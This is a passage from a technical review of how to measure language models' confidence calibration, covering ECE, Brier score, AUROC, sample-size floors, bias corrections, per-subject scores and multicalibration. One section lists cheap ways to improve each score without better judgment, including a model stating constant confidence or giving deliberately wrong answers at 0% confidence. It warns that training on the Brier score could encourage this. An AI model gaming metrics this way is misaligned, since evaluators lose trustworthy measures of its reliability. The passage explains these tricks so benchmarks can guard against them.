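Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class classifiers. They generated the correct labels from a known formula for each classifier, so they could compare each estimate with the true calibration error. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the absolute error but only 37% of the squared error. It was among the most accurate methods, though for absolute error it was statistically tied with an ordinary ECE that used 15 equal-count bins. Methods that fit and test on the same answers were better than V-ECE at ranking models by absolute error. This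 is a drawback for leaderboards, where people usually look at the ranking.

V-ECE can also split the error into overconfident and underconfident parts. Berta and colleagues define these relative to 50%, so a model with 30% confidence in answers that are correct 40% of the time counts as overconfident that its answers are wrong. That model is underconfident in the sense normally used in calibration studies of language models, so an evaluator who wants the usual meaning would have to change the definition.

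None of the three methods has been used much on language models' stated confidence. They are better ways of estimating the same thing as ECE, so they share its main weakness, and Model C counts as perfectly calibrated under all three.

### The cheapest way to improve each score

A developer who wants a better score can often get one without making the model any better at judging its answers.

| Metric | Cheapest improvement | Effect in the examples |
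|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap | Subtract the same amount from every confidence | B goes from 0.19 to 0 |
| ECE and RMS calibration error | State the model's overall accuracy every time | B goes from 0.19 to 0 |
| Brier score | State the overall accuracy, or give deliberately wrong answers at 0% | B goes from 0.196 to 0.16, A from 0.12 to 0.072 |
| AUROC | State lower confidence on subjects known to be hard | C goes from 0.5 to 0.75 |

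The first two tricks require only a rough idea of the model's accuracy. On a benchmark as hard as HLE, even that is unnecessary. The random numbers that Han and colleagues tried would have cut o1's calibration error from 83% to 45% and o4-mini's from 57% to 39%.

Stating the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer also improves B's Brier score, but only to 0.16, which equals the difficulty term. To score lower with the same answers, a model has to give higher confidence, on average, to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

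A proper scoring rule does not stop a model from changing its answers to improve its score. The label records whether the model's own answer is right, so a model can guarantee a perfect Brier score on any question by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. If A did this on its 20 harder questions, its Brier score would improve from 0.12 to 0.072 and its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.86, while its ECE would stay at 0. Only its accuracy would get worse, falling from 80% to 72%. Training a model on the Brier score alone could unintentionally encourage this behavior, which is a good reason never to report or optimize the score without accuracy.

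In the earlier example, C got 48 of 50 history questions right and 32 of 50 chemistry questions. If C stated 96% confidence for every history answer and 64% for every chemistry answer, its AUROC would be 0.75, the same as A's, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong chemistry answers. Users benefit from knowing that the model is weaker at chemistry, but a high AUROC on a mixed benchmark can come entirely from differences in confidence between subjects.

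### Which numbers tell the models apart

ECE and AUROC together distinguish A, B and C. Neither is enough alone, because A and C tie on ECE, and B and C tie on AUROC. The confidence gap could replace ECE for these three models, but it would miss D's errors.

The Brier score gives each of the three models a different value and ranks them sensibly, with A first and B last. But it doesn't show why they differ, and models with opposite faults can tie. If A had stated 70% instead of 90% and 20% instead of 40%, it would have been 20 points underconfident on every answer, and its Brier score would have been 0.16, the same as C's. Raising the stated confidence afterwards would easily fix the underconfident version of A, but no adjustment to C's numbers can fix C, because they don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

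A benchmark with room for three numbers besides accuracy should report the Brier score, ECE and AUROC. The Brier score is the best of the three for ranking models with similar accuracy, because a model cannot improve it by misstating its confidence in the answers it gives. ECE measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, and AUROC measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The confidence gap takes no extra computation and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall, which ECE does not.

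## How many questions a calibration score needs

Any benchmark score is an estimate, because a benchmark includes only a sample of the possible questions. Accuracy measured on 200 questions may be too high or too low, but it is right on average. ECE is usually too high on a small test, and for a perfectly calibrated model it cannot be too low.

### Why a calibrated model scores above zero

Suppose a model gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, and each one has an 80% chance of being right. On average, it will get 16 right, but it will get exactly 16 only 22% of the time. It might get 18, which looks like 10 points of underconfidence, or 14, which looks like 10 points of overconfidence. Over many bins, these chance differences average out to about zero, but ECE counts only their size, so they don't cancel.

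If m answers in a bin each have probability p of being right, the bin's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/m). A normally distributed quantity is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations away from its mean. If every bin has the same m and p, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is therefore about

$$\text{floor} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

These examples assume p is 0.8 in every bin to keep the arithmetic simple, although a calibrated model's accuracy varies from bin to bin. With 200 questions in 10 equal bins, m is 20 and the floor is about 7 percentage points. With 2,500 questions, m is 250 and the floor is about 2 points. The floor is a quarter higher if p is 0.5 and just over half as high if p is 0.95.

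The floor also depends on how many bins the model fills. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 80% confidence to all 200 answers fills only one bin, and its floor is 2.3 points. A leaderboard with 200 questions will usually rank it above a perfectly calibrated model that spreads its answers over ten bins, although users learn more from the second model's confidence.

ConfidenceBench has 200 questions, and its three most accurate models had ECEs between 0.067 and 0.086. With that many questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.07 by chance if its answers were spread evenly across ten bins. Those three scores are therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344 is strong evidence of it. ConfidenceBench asked every question three times, which averages out variation in a model's answers but does not increase the number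 of questions sampled.

RMS calibration error has a slightly higher floor, because squaring the differences removes the factor of 0.8. The function that HLE appears to use puts 100 answers in each bin, so a calibrated model with accuracy near 50% would score up to about 5%. Adding questions would not lower this, because the function would create more bins instead of larger ones. Chatterjee and Barber found a persistent upward bias of this kind when they used one bin for every 20 answers, so that the number of bins grew with the test. The bias has little effect on HLE's current results, since a measured error of 20% would fall only to about 19% without it.

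### Why better models suffer more

When a bin is really 20 points off, chance makes the measured distance a little larger or smaller, and these changes mostly cancel. When a bin is only 2 points off, chance often reverses the direction of the difference, and ECE counts the reversed difference as a positive distance too. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) gives the expected distance for a bin with true error μ and standard deviation σ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

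$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} + \mu\left[1 - 2\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\right]$$

If μ is zero, this reduces to the floor. With ten equal bins, 80% accuracy and the same true error in every bin, it gives these results:

| True calibration error | Expected ECE, 200 questions | Expected ECE, 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
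| 20% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

On a 200-question benchmark, eliminating a true calibration error of 5 points would lower the expected ECE by only about 1 point. As models become better calibrated, benchmarks will therefore need more questions to measure further progress.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect for a language model with a large calibration error. The researchers repeatedly drew subsets from WinoBias, a set of 771 sentences that test for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. The average ECE was 0.263 on 50 sentences and 0.240 on 500, so the smaller subsets overstated the error only slightly. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.038 compared with 0.008. The 0.008 is too low because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences overlap heavily. For 500 new sentences, the standard deviation would be about 0.013.

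### Wide bins and the opposite error

An evaluator can lower the floor by using fewer, wider bins, but real overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin, as in the earlier example of a bin from 80% to 90%. ECE can therefore be too high because of chance or too low because the bins are wide, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

To study these errors, Roelofs and colleagues needed classifiers with a known true calibration error. They fitted curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten real image classifiers, generated artificial answers from those curves, and compared the measured error with the true one. They used the RMS version and found that the best number of bins grew with the number of answers. They also ran simulations in which they set the true error themselves:

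- With 200 answers, a measured error of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.
- With 5,000 answers, the standard binned score could still be 2 points too high for a perfectly calibrated model.
- With fewer than 500 answers, a test that wrongly flagged calibrated models 5% of the time could reliably detect only errors above 10%.
- Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers.

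The last two results assume that confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that uses only a few confidence values, or is overconfident by the same amount at all of them, could need fewer answers.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, worked out the trade-off mathematically. For B bins of equal width and n answers, they prove that the expected difference between ECE and the true error is at most

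$$\underbrace{\frac{1+L}{B}}_{\text{wide bins}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}}_{\text{chance}}$$

where L limits how fast accuracy can change as confidence changes. More bins reduce the first term and increase the second. The best B grows in proportion to the cube root of n, and with that choice the bound shrinks only as one over the cube root of n. Halving it takes eight times as many questions, whereas halving the margin of error on accuracy takes four times as many.

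The bound is too loose to use as a margin of error. For 2,500 questions and L equal to 1, it is almost 20 points even with the best number of bins. It also assumes that confidence varies continuously. If a model states only a few percentages, each can have its own bin, which removes the bound's first term. The error from chance then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for accuracy.

### The confidence gap needs fewer questions

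The confidence gap is a single average over all the answers, so chance differences in opposite directions cancel and a calibrated model's expected gap is zero. If a model always states the same confidence and is right 80% of the time, the number of questions needed to measure its gap to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \approx 246$$

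Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,540 questions.

When confidence varies, the variance of the difference between confidence and correctness replaces 0.8 × 0.2. This variance equals the Brier score minus the square of the gap. Model A from the earlier examples has a Brier score of 0.12 and no gap, so about 185 questions are enough for a margin of 5 points. Model D, whose confidence is misleading, needs about 292. If a benchmark also reports the Brier score, readers can use the same formula to calculate the margin of error for a published gap.

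The Brier score is also a plain average without ECE's upward bias, and unlike the gap it registers errors like D's.

### Correcting the bias

Evaluators can remove the bias exactly for squared error within fixed bins. The estimator that Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, use for a bin of m answers is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}(y_a - s_a)(y_b - s_b)$$

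where s is an answer's confidence, y is its correctness label, and the sum covers every pair of different answers in the bin. The ordinary squared distance also multiplies each answer's difference by itself. Those products are never negative, even for a calibrated model, and leaving them out removes the bias.

Suppose 14 of the 20 answers in the 80% confidence bin are right. The ordinary squared distance is 0.01, or an error of 10 points. The corrected estimate is −0.001, because a shortfall of 10 points is about what chance produces in a bin that small. If only 12 are right, the corrected estimate is 0.027, or an error of about 17 points instead of the uncorrected 20.

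Berta and colleagues prove that ECE has no exact correction of this kind, since an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest setting. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, two approximate corrections did better than the usual equal-width score. Subtracting the estimated bias worked better for perfectly calibrated models, while their own version of ECE worked better for realistic, miscalibrated ones. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the Roelofs version for all its calibration results on language models.

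Another approach is to accept a score that tends to be too low, such as V-ECE. In Berta and colleagues' benchmark, most methods that fit and test on the same answers overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, while V-ECE and its variants did so in 13% to 34%.

The simplest remedy is to simulate the floor and publish it next to the score. The evaluator keeps the model's actual confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE of the result. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of scores a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would get. The method works with any formula or bins, and it suits stated percentages because it accounts for how they cluster. With 200 questions and ten equal bins at 80% accuracy, a calibrated model would score above about 10% in one test out of 20. With 2,500 questions,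 that threshold falls to 2.8%.

### Intervals for calibration scores

Many researchers calculate error bars with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original ones, with some questions repeated and others left out, and recompute the score. They repeat this many times and use the range of the middle 95% of scores as the error bar.

The bootstrap shows how much a score varies from sample to sample but does not remove its bias. When the score is near zero, the bootstrap makes the bias worse, because resampling adds chance differences to those already in the data. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smooth ECE of 0.0116 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,000 MMLU questions, which is below its 95% bootstrap interval of 0.0119 to 0.0179.

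Sun and colleagues found in simulations that bootstrap intervals contain the true error much less often than they should when that error is small. Their own interval starts from the corrected squared error. The random error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of answers for a miscalibrated model, and faster for a calibrated one. If the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated model, the interval includes zero. Taking square roots of the endpoints gives an interval for RMS calibration error.

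The method has several conditions:

- Accuracy has to change smoothly with confidence.
- The model's confidences have to cover the whole possible range, so that every bin gains answers as the test grows.
- The number of bins has to grow with the test, but not too fast. In the standard case, it has to grow faster than the fourth root of n and slower than n.
- The questions have to be independent of each other and of the model's training data.

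These guarantees hold for large tests, but the intervals also performed as intended in simulations with only 100 answers. Stated percentages that cluster on a few round numbers violate the second condition. Public benchmark questions may violate the last condition, because models may have trained on them. When Sun and colleagues mixed training images into an image classifier's test set, its estimated calibration error moved toward zero.

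The method used to compute a confidence interval can change the conclusion about whether a model is miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5% for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The bootstrap gave an interval of 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration. Their own method gave an interval of 0 to 8.3%, which includes zero and so is consistent with good calibration.

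They also tested four open language models on the 100 Business Ethics questions in MMLU. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECEs were 37.3% for Llama 2 7B, 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, 9.0% for Qwen3 8B and 7.2% for Qwen3 14B. Only Llama 2 was significantly miscalibrated. A calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 14% if its 100 answers filled the 20 bins evenly, and less if they filled fewer bins. The other three models may still be miscalibrated, because a test this small could easily miss a moderate error.

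### Telling two models apart

Kong and colleagues use a model's base version to correct the overconfidence of its post-trained version without correctness labels. Their method works best if the base version is better calibrated, so they measured how many labelled questions an evaluator would need to confirm that it is.

They drew 1,000 random subsets of a given size from a benchmark and computed both versions' ECEs on each, using ten equal-width bins. They then looked for the smallest size at which the base version had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of subsets, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The table gives the average number of questions, with the difference between the two ECEs on the full benchmark in brackets:

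| | MMLU | MMLU-Redux | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 (25 points) | 49 (23 points) | 78 (17 points) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 (15 points) | 126 (11 points) | 750 (3 points) |
| Qwen3 8B | 110 (12 points) | 159 (10 points) | 197 (7 points) |

A few dozen questions are enough to compare two models whose calibration scores differ by 20 points or more, even though the floor narrows the measured difference by raising the better-calibrated model's score more.

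A new test would need roughly 1,900 questions, rather than 750, to reach the same reliability. CommonsenseQA has only 1,221 questions in the set that Kong and colleagues used, so subsets of 750 share most of their questions and give similar results. Even on the full set, each of the two ECEs has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. If those errors are independent, the 3.4-point difference between the ECEs is barely larger than its own margin of error.

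Most leaderboard comparisons involve small differences. For the confidence gap, if two models are each right 80% of the time and state a constant confidence, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d is about

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.16 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The formula gives 250 questions for a difference of 10 points, 1,000 for 5 points and 6,300 for 2 points. It assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated. If the models tend to miss the same questions, an evaluator who compares them question by question can use fewer questions.

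*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) shows the problem with very small tests. It used 47 trick questions, each asked three times, to study how the amount of reasoning affects calibration. One setting had an ECE of 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.049 across runs, and another had an ECE of 0.044. The paper rightly says that these two are indistinguishable. It also gives 40 to 50 answers as the minimum for a stable ECE, which seems far too low given the other results here.

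### What different benchmark sizes can support

The table below assumes 80% accuracy, constant confidence for the confidence gap, and ten equally filled bins for ECE. At 50% accuracy, every figure would be about a quarter larger. The ECE column shows the score that a perfectly calibrated model would exceed only once in 20 tests, so a score below that is not good evidence of miscalibration. The last column shows the difference between two models' confidence gaps that an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting. Reports on a benchmark with fewer than about 500 questions should give the confidence gap and Brier score more prominence than ECE, and should never print ECE without its floor.

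| Questions | Example | Margin of error on the gap | ECE that suggests miscalibration | Detectable difference in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Business Ethics in MMLU | ±8 points | above 14% | 16 points |
| 200 | ConfidenceBench | ±5.5 points | above 10% | 11 points |
| 500 | | ±3.5 points | above 6% | 7 points |
| 1,221 | CommonsenseQA | ±2.2 points | above 4% | 4.5 points |
| 2,500 | HLE | ±1.6 points | above 2.8% | 3.2 points |
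| 14,000 | MMLU | ±0.7 points | above 1.2% | 1.3 points |

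## Calibration by subject area

Most large benchmarks mix many subjects, and a good overall score can hide a subject in which the model's confidence is useless. Suppose a model answers 100 law questions and 100 physics questions. In each subject, it gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 60% to the other half:

| | Law | Physics | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 90% confidence | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
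| Right at 60% confidence | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole test because, at each confidence level, its overconfidence in one subject cancels its underconfidence in the other. In physics it is right 80% of the time whatever confidence it states, so checking only its 60% answers there is no better than checking answers at random. The overall AUROC of 0.70 does not show this.

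An evaluator can find such a subject only by scoring each subject separately, which leaves far fewer questions for each score.

### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

The Metacognitive Profile Atlas examines calibration by subject area on MMLU. Cacioli sorted 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects into six groups in advance, leaving out college medicine because it fitted two of them. Cacioli drew 250 questions from each group and put all 1,500 to 33 models in March and April 2026. The prompt did not ask the models to reason before answering. Timeouts and unusable responses left 16 models with fewer than 1,500 scored answers.

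The Atlas measures discrimination, not calibration, so a model that was 30 points overconfident throughout a subject could still have an AUROC of 0.9 there. These are the averages over the 33 models:

| Group | Mean AUROC | Models with their best score here | Models with their worst score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
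| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Comparing six groups in pairs takes 15 tests, and a few may look significant by chance. Cacioli therefore used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. After the correction, the applied group scored significantly higher than four others (humanities, social, science and formal reasoning). Its lead over factual recall was not significant, and neither was any difference among the other five groups. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group came first every time, and formal reasoning and science were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time.

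The order does not simply follow difficulty, since average accuracy was lowest on applied questions (83%) and highest on humanities (92%). Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, which gives the model a clearer signal of whether its answer is right, while plausible steps in a formal problem can lead to a wrong answer. The Atlas does not test this explanation.

Tao and colleagues found nearly the reverse on MMLU-Pro. Across their 80 models, average AUROC was over 10% higher on mathematics, biology, health and physics than on law, philosophy, history and psychology. They prompted the models to reason step by step, which may make mistakes in mathematics easier to detect. Their questions and most of their models were also different, so neither ordering will necessarily hold for another benchmark or prompt.

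### The number of errors sets the precision

The Atlas's results for individual models are much less precise than its averages. It has 198 AUROC scores, one for each of 33 models in each of six groups. The median number of wrong answers behind a score is 20, and 28 of the scores rest on fewer than ten. The median width of the 95% intervals is 0.20, about twice the difference between the best and worst group averages.

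AUROC is in effect an average over the wrong answers, so it is imprecise when there are few of them, however many right answers there are. A model with 92% accuracy on 250 questions gets 230 right and 20 wrong. For a true AUROC of 0.7, a standard approximation then gives an interval about 0.21 wide. Another 230 right answers would narrow it only to 0.20. Halving the original width takes about 80 errors, which means 1,000 questions at 92% accuracy or 2,000 at 96%.

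Better models therefore have less certain scores. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95% of the Atlas's questions right and made only eight errors in humanities. Its AUROC there is 0.70, with an interval from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.94 (nearly perfect).

A narrow confidence interval can also mislead when errors are few. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on science, where the interval runs only from 0.47 to 0.50. Cacioli concludes that the difference is not sampling noise, but the science score rests on seven errors among 171 answers. The published numbers are consistent with all seven errors having the model's top confidence, along with all but about five of the right answers. Resampling seven errors with the same confidence always gives errors with that confidence, so the interval leaves out the main uncertainty, which is how often the model's science errors come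 with lower confidence. If a third of them did, the AUROC would be about 0.65, and seven errors would still all have top confidence about 6% of the time.

Cacioli tested repeatability by splitting each model's questions into random halves and comparing the two sets of six group scores. The median correlation between halves was about 0.16, where 1 means the same pattern of strong and weak subjects and 0 means no relationship. The standard correction for the halves being shorter than the full test raises this only to 0.27. The models' overall AUROCs were far more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.87. Cacioli therefore releases the individual profiles for exploration only.

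With 250 questions, the margin of error on the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 5 points either way at 80% accuracy to 3.4 points at 92%. But at high accuracy a user mostly wants to know how often the model is wrong, and 20 errors in 250 questions are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 5% to 12%. That range makes it hard to tell whether a stated confidence of 95% is accurate or badly overconfident.

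### How many questions each subject has

A perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 10 points on a 100-question subject, by the floor formula given earlier, with ten equal bins and 80% accuracy. This table applies the same formula to the smallest and largest subjects in four benchmarks:

| | Smallest subject | Floor | Largest subject | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 100 questions (several subjects) | 10 points | 1,534 (professional law) | 2.6 points |
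| MMLU-Pro | 381 (history) | 5 points | 1,351 (mathematics) | 2.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 19 (biology) | 23 points | 93 (chemistry) | 10 points |
| HLE, text-only questions | 64 (engineering) | 13 points | 976 (mathematics) | 3 points |

*MMLU-Pro* (2024) has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, which is a large number per subject by current standards. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives the number of questions per field in GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, and warns that each field has fewer than 100. A model that answers 90% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly makes about 20 errors in total, as many as a typical model makes in one group of the Atlas.

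The HLE counts come from *ReThinker* (2026) and cover the 2,158 questions without images. On HLE, right answers can be scarcer than errors. A model with 20% accuracy has about 13 right answers in engineering, which limits the precision of its AUROC estimate just as having only 13 errors would.

Larger benchmarks solve the problem only for broad subjects. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 questions, including 7,892 in engineering and 2,755 in medicine, but its 285 subfields average only 93 questions each. Wang and colleagues deliberately included 2,000 questions in each of their six areas. MMLU has enough questions for a more precise Atlas, because the six groups contain between 987 and 3,610 questions. If all the questions were used, a model at 92% accuracy would make about 80 errors in the smallest group.

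### What the MMLU-Pro subsampling test shows

In 2025, Tao and colleagues tested how much of MMLU-Pro an evaluator needs to estimate ECE and AUROC. They had discarded many unreadable responses, up to about 5,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model, and wanted to know whether the remaining answers were enough. They took GPT-4.1 Mini's answers to the full benchmark, drew samples of 10% to 90% that covered every field, and repeated each draw 50 times. ECE and AUROC stayed close to their full-set values in samples with at least half the questions.

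Some of that stability is automatic, because samples that each contain at least half of the same 12,032 questions overlap heavily. When each sample is half the benchmark, the spread is about 30% smaller than it would be with entirely new questions. The test also drew its samples at random, but models' failures to follow instructions are not random, so the test cannot show that discarding the responses that didn't follow instructions was harmless.

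Half the benchmark is a cautious recommendation for an overall score. GPT-4.1 Mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.168, and a tenth of the benchmark would be enough to measure its confidence gap to within about 2.4 points. But half may be too little for a single subject, because it would leave about 190 history questions, with an ECE floor of 7 points.

### Averaging over questions or over subjects

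A benchmark can weight all questions equally or all subjects equally. The choice matters on HLE because, as Sharma, Nadela and Matteson report in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. Suppose a model is 10 points overconfident in mathematics and 40 points overconfident in the other seven subjects. Its overconfidence averages 28 points across questions and 36 points across subjects.

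Khanmohammadi and colleagues give six datasets equal weight in their main results. The smallest, on finance, has 1,138 questions and the largest, on law, has 21,167, so each finance question counts nearly 19 times as much as each law question. Equal weighting prevents law from dominating, but it gives the noisiest results the same influence as the most precise ones.

For ECE, pooling all the questions differs from averaging the subjects' scores in more than weighting, because pooling lets errors in different subjects cancel. In the law and physics example, the pooled ECE is 0 and the average is 0.15. The average also keeps the upward bias of every small subject. On MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have a pooled ECE below 1 point. But the subjects have about 250 questions each on average, so the same model's average subject ECE would be more than 6 points.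 Adding more subjects of that size would not reduce that average.

GPT-5.4's AUROC in the Atlas averages 0.695 across the six groups but is 0.649 on all the questions together, because the overall figure also compares right answers in one subject with wrong answers in another.

Neither weighting will match every user's mix of questions. If a benchmark publishes the confidence gap, Brier score and number of questions for each subject, a hospital or law firm can apply its own weights. This gives exact overall values for the gap and the Brier score, but calculating ECE or AUROC exactly requires the individual answers.

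### Borrowing strength from other subjects

An evaluator can get more out of small subjects with a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates all the subjects together. It treats each subject's true confidence gap as a draw from a common distribution and pulls noisy estimates toward the overall average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{overall gap} + w\,(\text{subject gap} - \text{overall gap}), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

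Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between subjects, n is the number of questions in the subject, and σ² is the variance of the difference between confidence and correctness on a single answer. Suppose the overall gap is 5 points, τ is 5 points and accuracy is 80%. If a subject with 100 questions has a measured gap of 15 points, w is 0.61 and the estimate is 11 points. The margin of error falls from 8 points to about 6. With 19 questions, the estimate is 7 points and the margin falls from 18 points to about 9.

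The gain depends on assuming that nothing known in advance sets a subject apart. If a model is far more overconfident in one small subject than in the others, the method will pull that subject's estimate toward the average and understate the problem, which may be the one readers most need to know about. The evaluator also has to estimate τ from the data. MMLU's 57 subjects are enough to do this, but GPQA Diamond's three are far too few.

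The evidence for natural groupings of subjects is poor, which weakens the case for pooling only related ones. Cacioli checked whether models with high AUROC in one MMLU subject also had high AUROC in others. The average correlation between subjects was 0.173 both within and across groups.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar result for accuracy, using 428 multiple-choice HLE questions and 29 models. After they controlled for general ability, the pattern of right and wrong answers was almost as similar between subjects as within them. They also report that a single factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variation, but this is weak evidence because their formula gives a value near 100% for almost any test this long when the fitted model has only one factor. Both findings concern accuracy rather than calibration, and a model could be equally able in two subjects but overconfident in only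 one.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration asks for calibration within every one of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. For every confidence level p and every group g,

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{question in } g) = p$$

Multicalibration requires a model's confidence to be calibrated within each of several groups, even when the groups overlap. For example, a question about medical regulation can belong to both medicine and law, and the model's confidence has to be calibrated across the questions in each subject. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018, and Detommaso and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024.

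Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, published in October, use a correction procedure that works on answers with known correctness labels:

1. Find the combination of group and confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ most, giving more weight to combinations with many answers.
2. Replace the confidence there with the observed accuracy.
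3. Repeat until every group's remaining error is small enough.

They tested it on Qwen3-8B, using a version of P(True) as the confidence. For MMLU they formed 39 overlapping topics by grouping questions with similar text, and scored the results on 4,126 questions that they had not used to fit the corrections. The topic columns show squared calibration errors, so 0.01 corresponds to an RMS error of 10 points:

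| Correction | Brier score | Average topic error | Worst topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all questions | 0.137 | 0.011 | 0.061 |
| Corrections by topic | 0.127 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Corrections by topic and type of reasoning | 0.112 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

A single correction applied across all topics produced most of the improvement in calibration, so Qwen3-8B's miscalibration on MMLU was largely shared across topics. Correcting by topic halved the calibration error in the worst topic, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the two error estimates have standard errors of about 0.02 each.

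The errors that remain after correcting by topic may be mostly noise. Topics average about 160 test questions, and at that size a perfectly calibrated model with ten filled bins would still have a squared error of around 0.008. With 40 questions, the smallest topic size that the selection rule clearly allows, the error would be around 0.03. These two values almost exactly match the average and worst remaining errors.

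Topics mattered more on PopQA, a set of short factual questions on which the model was right only 21% of the time. With a single correction for all topics, the calibration error averaged 0.041 across topics and reached 0.436 on the worst one. Correcting each topic separately cut the average to 0.009 and the worst to 0.090.

A model can be well calibrated on a topic overall but badly calibrated on groups of answers within it. After the topic corrections, Fedorova and colleagues looked at computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, where average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. Where the model's written reasoning contained more than one serious candidate answer, only 50% of the answers were right, compared with 91% of the rest. This example covered fewer than 100 answers, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Still, using ten such features of the reasoning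 as extra groups lowered the Brier score on all four of their benchmarks, by between 4.5% and 15%.

Multicalibration needs labelled answers that represent the questions a model will face. Topic corrections fitted on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. A benchmark that aims to measure the model itself should also score its original confidence, because scores computed after correction reflect the evaluator's changes. Benchmarks can usefully borrow multicalibration's practice of checking every subject and reporting the worst result, together with the score that chance alone would produce.

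### Subject-level claims that current benchmarks can support

The confidence gap is the easiest calibration score to use for individual subjects. In a 100-question subject at 80% accuracy, a calibrated model will show a gap of more than 8 points about one time in 20. MMLU has 57 subjects, so around three could look miscalibrated by chance. The next table shows how large a gap must be to stand out from chance variation after allowing for the number of subjects in the benchmark. Like the earlier table of benchmark sizes, it assumes 80% accuracy and constant confidence.

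| | Subjects | Gap needed in the smallest subject | Gap needed in the largest subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 13 points | 3.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 | 6 points | 3 points |
| HLE, text-only questions | 8 | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 22 points | 10 points |

MMLU-Pro can support claims about moderate overconfidence in any of its subjects, and HLE can do so for mathematics. MMLU's small subjects can reveal only large calibration errors. GPQA Diamond has too few biology questions to support useful claims about calibration in biology, and even in chemistry and physics it can detect only gaps of about 10 points or more between confidence and accuracy.

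Claims about discrimination need more caution. The Atlas supports the finding that, averaged over many models, stated confidence separates right from wrong MMLU answers better on applied questions than on formal or scientific ones, but a 0.05 lead in AUROC on the applied group does not justify choosing one model over another for legal work. Any benchmark that publishes AUROC by subject should also print the numbers of right and wrong answers, because a score based on fewer than about 80 of either is too uncertain for comparing strong models.

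## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Calibration scores can mislead when one model is much more accurate than another, even with plenty of questions in every subject. Suppose two models give 95% confidence to every answer, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. The first has an ECE of 0.35 and the second 0.05, and this gap comes entirely from the difference in accuracy.

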